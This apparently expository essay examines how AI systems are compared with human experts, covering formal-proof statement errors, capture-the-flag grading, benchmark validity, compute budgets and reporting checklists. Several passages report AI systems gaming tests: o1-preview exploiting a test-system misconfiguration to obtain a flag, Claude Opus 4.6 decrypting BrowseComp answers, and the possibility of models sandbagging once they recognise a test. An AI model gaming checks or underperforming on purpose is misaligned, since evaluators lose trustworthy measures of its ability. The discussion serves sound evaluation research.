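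Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version omits "greater than 2", it is false, because 2 is even but isn't the sum of two primes. A system could disprove it in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the original conjecture would remain open. This matters for the Erdős benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, where a disproof counts as a solution.

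Lean's conventions can cause subtler mismatches. For the natural numbers, subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0 instead of an error. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore be false in cases its author never considered. The opposite problem can arise when a theorem's assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem is easy to prove, but the proof doesn't establish the intended result.

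Mistakes in a problem's statement are much easier to look for than errors in a long proof, since a mathematician has to read only the statement and its definitions. Testing the statement on small cases and trying to prove that its assumptions contradict each other also help. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a good reason to recheck the statement.

People write most mathematics in ordinary language, so their proofs must be translated into a formal language before Lean can check them. Ma and colleagues call automatic translation of such proofs brittle and extremely challenging. A failed translation doesn't show that the original proof was wrong, so Lean can confirm that a proof is correct much more reliably than it can identify a wrong one.

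### Flags and vulnerability reports

A flag in a hacking contest proves that the solver obtained the hidden string, but not that they got it by exploiting the flaw the task's author planted.

OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes a contest task given to an early version, o1-preview. The target machine had failed to start, which should have made the task impossible, but the model found a configuration mistake in the test system itself and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag. The flag was genuine, so an automatic marker would have counted the task as solved.

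Human competitors also find routes that the organisers didn't foresee, and they normally keep the points. Finding an easier way in is part of hacking, so an AI system that attacks the same target should get the same credit. But researchers who turn old contest tasks into a benchmark run them on new systems, which may have shortcuts that the original teams never had. A cryptography task can then become a test of whether an agent notices a badly configured server, and the recorded human solving time would be for a different task from the one the agent solved.

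Broken tasks can also lower every score, just as a bad key does. If the target doesn't run properly and has no shortcut, nobody can get the flag. Evaluators need to read the records of both successes and failures to find these faults, because if they read only the surprising successes, they will correct only the errors that favour the AI.

Unlike capture-the-flag exercises, reports of flaws in real software have no flag that a computer can check. A computer can rerun a test case to confirm that a fault exists, but someone who knows how people use the program must decide whether the fault is a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers, for example, classified most of Anthropic's November reports as ordinary bugs.

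Graders must also judge how severe a bug is, which depends on how the software is used. The same bug may be critical in a web server that accepts data from strangers but trivial in a tool that only reads its owner's files. Outside reviewers rejected more than a third of the high or critical ratings they checked from Claude Mythos Preview. A comparison using the model's own ratings would therefore have credited it with about 1.6 times as many serious findings as one using the reviewers' ratings.

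Inconsistent ratings can also affect statistics for the whole industry. Epoch AI's tracker of the public CVE catalogue shows a dramatic rise in high and critical vulnerabilities around the time Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. The timing is a reason to take the rise seriously, and many of the flaws are certainly real. But if overworked maintainers increasingly accept the severity a model suggests, the number of flaws rated as serious will grow faster than the danger. Checking this would require experts to rate a sample of old and new entries by the same standard, without knowing which ones AI had found.

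## Task selection and unequal conditions

Even a well-graded test can mislead if its tasks differ from the work that experts do, or if people and AI systems attempt them under different conditions. A mathematician may spend months looking for a question worth answering, and a security team may spend years keeping intruders out of a network. Benchmarks contain very little of either kind of work because both are hard to turn into scored tasks.

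### How benchmark tasks compare with expert work

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Only 32.4% included a human baseline, so about two-thirds can't directly support any claim about human-level performance. The review stops at 2024, so it leaves out most of the newer tests that use live networks or unpublished research.

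A model's score on a reused human exam may not carry over to other problems. The AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A model that can run Python has little trouble with larger numbers, so the effect of problem choice can depend on the test conditions.

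Most mathematics tests use problems that somebody has already stated and whose answers are easy to check. A mathematician who turns weeks of research into a FrontierMath question has already decided what to ask, found suitable definitions and established that there is an answer. Knowing that an answer exists helps the solver, whereas someone working on an open question has to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and when to give up. Building a theory is even harder to test, since it may take decades to learn whether a new definition is useful. Final-answer grading also gives no credit for explaining a result, which is a large part of a mathematician's job and was still a weakness of the AI systems in First Proof's October round.

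The name of a benchmark is weak evidence of what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If reasoning tests and knowledge tests measured separate abilities, rankings on two reasoning tests should agree more closely than rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Often they didn't, and in some cases rankings agreed more closely between benchmarks with the same format than between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

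The strong correlation between reasoning and knowledge in these results doesn't prove that they are the same ability. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, just as older children tend to be taller and know more words. But people can have one ability without the other more easily than models can. A bright student, for example, can reason well and know very little. The same score on a "reasoning" test may therefore mean something different for a person and a model.

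### Targets with a known flaw and no defender

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers, 19 of which introduced or reported benchmarks. The benchmarks were split fairly evenly among contest tasks, known vulnerabilities from public databases, and broader scenarios with several machines or stages. Most recorded only success or failure. The contest tasks typically gave the agent one preselected target with no active defence. Another review, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), concluded that such closed puzzles can't support claims about planning a complete attack.

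Agents can succeed far more often when they are told about a flaw than when they have to find it themselves. He et al. describe a 2024 experiment by Fang et al. in which GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 (87%) when it had the public description of each flaw and one (7%) when it didn't. CyberGym-E2E, a newer benchmark, has 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw, demonstrate it and write a patch. The success rate was 7.6% for the full task and 82.3% when the agent only had to write the patch.

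Those success rates are out of date, since models have now found hundreds of flaws in Firefox alone. The gap between the two versions of each test is the more lasting result. Most professional testers have to find the flaw themselves, so a benchmark that supplies it leaves out the hardest part, at least for those models.

Defences can matter just as much. On the PACEbench benchmark, every agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. Only two of the 81 papers were about defence, but He and colleagues had searched for research on attacks and excluded work purely on detecting intruders. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues also found, in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), that benchmarks for security agents focus almost entirely on attacking or on whether the agent itself is safe. They know of none that tests both whether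 an agent is good at security work and whether it is safe to deploy, though an employer would want to know both.

Some security benchmarks involve no hacking. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight security benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. In four of them, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge rather than analysis. A language model has an obvious advantage on such questions over a professional who would normally look up the answer.

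### The two scores for o3-mini

OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI reported 11%. Both ran the model at its high effort setting, but OpenAI gave it a Python tool and counted first attempts, while Epoch AI used its own scaffold. The 21-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since it would be more than six standard errors if each had used 300 problems.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power during the test, or a different selection of problems. Elliot Glazer attributed the gap to longer reasoning time. He read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run and found that it had used the extra length to catch its own mistakes and try other approaches. He said the public had no way to get that level of performance from o3-mini.

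The scores by difficulty fit this explanation. OpenAI reported that the model scored more than 28% on Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time, which was nearly as high as its overall score. Epoch AI tested the model at medium effort and found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers. We would expect this difference if long reasoning helps most on hard problems, though a different selection of problems could also produce it.

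Which score is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding in 2025 whether to pay for o3-mini should have used the 11%, while someone predicting what AI the public would have a year later should have given more weight to the 32%. The average human team at MIT solved 19% of a different set of FrontierMath problems, so a rough comparison could put either the people or the model ahead, depending on whose score for the model it used.

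### Experiments with larger budgets

Researchers at the UK's AISI have since varied such conditions deliberately. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and analysed earlier results from two of AISI's security tests. On FrontierMath, for example, they let a model use ten million tokens per attempt instead of the usual one million. When a model's working notes became too long, the software replaced the older ones with a summary.

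Each model made five attempts at every task in each of two versions of the experiment, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the feedback showed whether each answer was right, and in the other it showed only that the software had saved the answer.

Larger budgets substantially improved results on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the security tests. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget every year may miss some of the progress. Resubmitting answers helped on every benchmark where the researchers tested it. However, the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so each extra solution raises the score by about eight percentage points.

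The feedback makes these results hard to compare with human scores in mathematics. An olympiad contestant cannot submit 999 answers and be told after each one whether it is correct, and a mathematician working on an open problem has nobody to ask. Hacking contests give every team this feedback, so it is fair to give it to an agent there too.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where an agent works in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. Members of a human team can tell one another what they have found, but independent attempts by a model can't do this unless a scaffold passes messages between them.

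AISI found that about 8% of the short security tasks in its own suite were solved only when models had a budget of at least ten million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Professionals given an hour for a day's work would presumably fail too, but that wouldn't show that they lacked the skill.

A larger budget doesn't always help, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit made very little difference, apparently because the model had been using its tokens unproductively. Doubling is a small increase compared with the tenfold one on FrontierMath, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a much larger budget.

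The effect of a larger budget also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation. Attacking agents typically used the extra money to explore for longer and have more chances to recover from mistakes. On the defensive test, finding the right records and checking the answer mattered more than the amount of searching. The researchers estimated results at smaller budgets by cutting off completed runs. This keeps everything else the same, but an agent that knew it had less to spend might have worked differently.

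### Why a score can understate a system

Faults in the testing software can produce extremely low scores. One security benchmark that Berriche and colleagues examined stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so it never reached an answer. Fixing this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

The method used to extract an answer from a response affected the scores of eight of the ten models in the audit, but the median difference was only 1.3 points. Small differences can still change a ranking. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

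Refusals lower scores too, as they did for two scaffolds in the ARTEMIS trial. Testing a version of the model without safeguards can reduce refusals, but removing safeguards can also lower performance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention an OpenAI model that did better on two chemistry and biology tests with its safeguards than without. They recommend testing both versions and reporting how many questions a model refused.

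A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. It could deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous, or refuse a task that looks like a trap. In the clearest case that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite, however, recognising the test was more likely to inflate a score than to lower it. The test was BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark whose answers Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted, and agents began to recognise it after processing about 30 million tokens. This suggests that the large budgets that bring out a model's ability may also give it more opportunity to work out that it is being tested.

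### Should the conditions be equal?

The main argument for equal limits is that they help isolate ability. If a person and an AI system have the same time, tools and number of attempts, a difference in their results has fewer other explanations. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar case for comparing successive models at matched budgets.

It is much easier to set equal conditions for two models than for a model and a person. Equal hours mean little when a system can run many copies at once, and equal spending depends on the price of computing, which can change within months. In the ARTEMIS trial, ten hours happened to cost nearly the same for a professional and for the version that came second, but the same money would have paid for more than 30 hours of the cheaper version.

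Testers can't equalise breadth of knowledge, because they can't remove most of what a model has read or give a mathematician time to read as much. Choosing problems that need little background, as Epoch AI did at MIT, is probably the nearest practical substitute. But this changes what the comparison measures, since knowledge is much of what makes someone an expert.

The alternative is to let each side work however suits it best, and report what it achieved and at what cost. This is more useful to a company deciding how to test its network, because the company has no reason to stop an agent from following eight leads at once or a professional from using a favourite tool.

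Comparing people and AI systems at their best is difficult. A person's best set-up now often includes an AI assistant, so the comparison may be between AI with human help and AI without it. The two sides also seldom get equal preparation. Developers can spend months improving a scaffold, while the human participants usually see the test once, so an AI system at its best may be competing against people who are well short of theirs.

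Testing both sides at several budgets avoids having to choose one fair limit. In this invented example, an expert costs $100 an hour:

| Budget per task | AI system's success rate | Expert's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45% | 5% |
| $100 | 60% | 35% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 80% |

A test with a $100 budget would put the system 25 points ahead, one with a $1,000 budget would put it 15 points behind, and both results would be correct. Most published comparisons report each side's result at only one budget, and the two budgets often differ.

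The number of attempts also depends on the purpose. The best of many attempts is informative for an attacker, who may need to succeed only once, but the worst matters more for a defender, who may lose the network by failing once in 20 attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues want evaluators to report the worst result and the spread as well as the average. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, starts by advising evaluators to state the purpose of an evaluation. This seems right, because no choice of conditions is fair for every purpose.

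### Checklists for reporting a comparison

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what an AI developer should disclose about a test. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test relates to, its construction and grading, the methods used to get the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it properly, because STREAM assesses only the reporting.

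McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests after consulting 23 experts, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Most of its criteria on grading, results and baselines would suit mathematics just as well.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025. None of the reports fully described how the developer had tried to get the best performance from its model. The cases they discuss show why such details matter. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test that asked for a single correct option, which hid o3's improvement over o1. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, which asks for every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

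Adding human scores after the fact can easily make a comparison unfair in a new way. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for these tests, so Reed and colleagues added some from other sources. They found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the rest, but they acknowledge that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

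For human baselines, STREAM repeatedly cites a checklist by Wei and colleagues (2025). They advise researchers to calculate beforehand how many participants a study needs. For example, if experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 35 experts to estimate their average to within five points with 95% confidence. Wei and colleagues also advise researchers to check for bias in recruitment, adapt the test so that people can take it comfortably, and disclose when participants answered only part of it. They recommend giving participants suitable time, tools and incentives, and reporting the same statistics for them as for the model, including the uncertainty.

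The table applies these points to the FrontierMath contest at MIT and to the trial by Lin and colleagues.

| Point to check | FrontierMath contest | ARTEMIS trial |
|---|---|---|
| Enough participants | no, eight teams | no, ten people |
| Qualifications stated | yes | yes |
| Unbiased recruitment | doubtful, one city | doubtful, partly by referral |
| Same tasks for both sides | yes, but chosen partly to suit people | yes, but with different instructions |
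| Suitable time | short for research-level problems | short for a penetration test |
| Suitable tools | internet and code, but no generative AI | standard security tools |
| Incentive to do well | prizes for the top three teams | flat fee |

Both studies disclosed enough detail to fill in this table, which many benchmarks do not. The flat fee is a weakness because a tester who found one flaw earned as much as one who found 13. Prizes can also distort effort, as the scoring at MIT may have done.

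The time limit would be the easiest weakness to investigate. Researchers could invite the same people back for a second session and see whether their scores kept rising, much as AISI does with models when it raises the token limit. If people gained a lot and the system gained little, the first result would mostly reflect the time limit.
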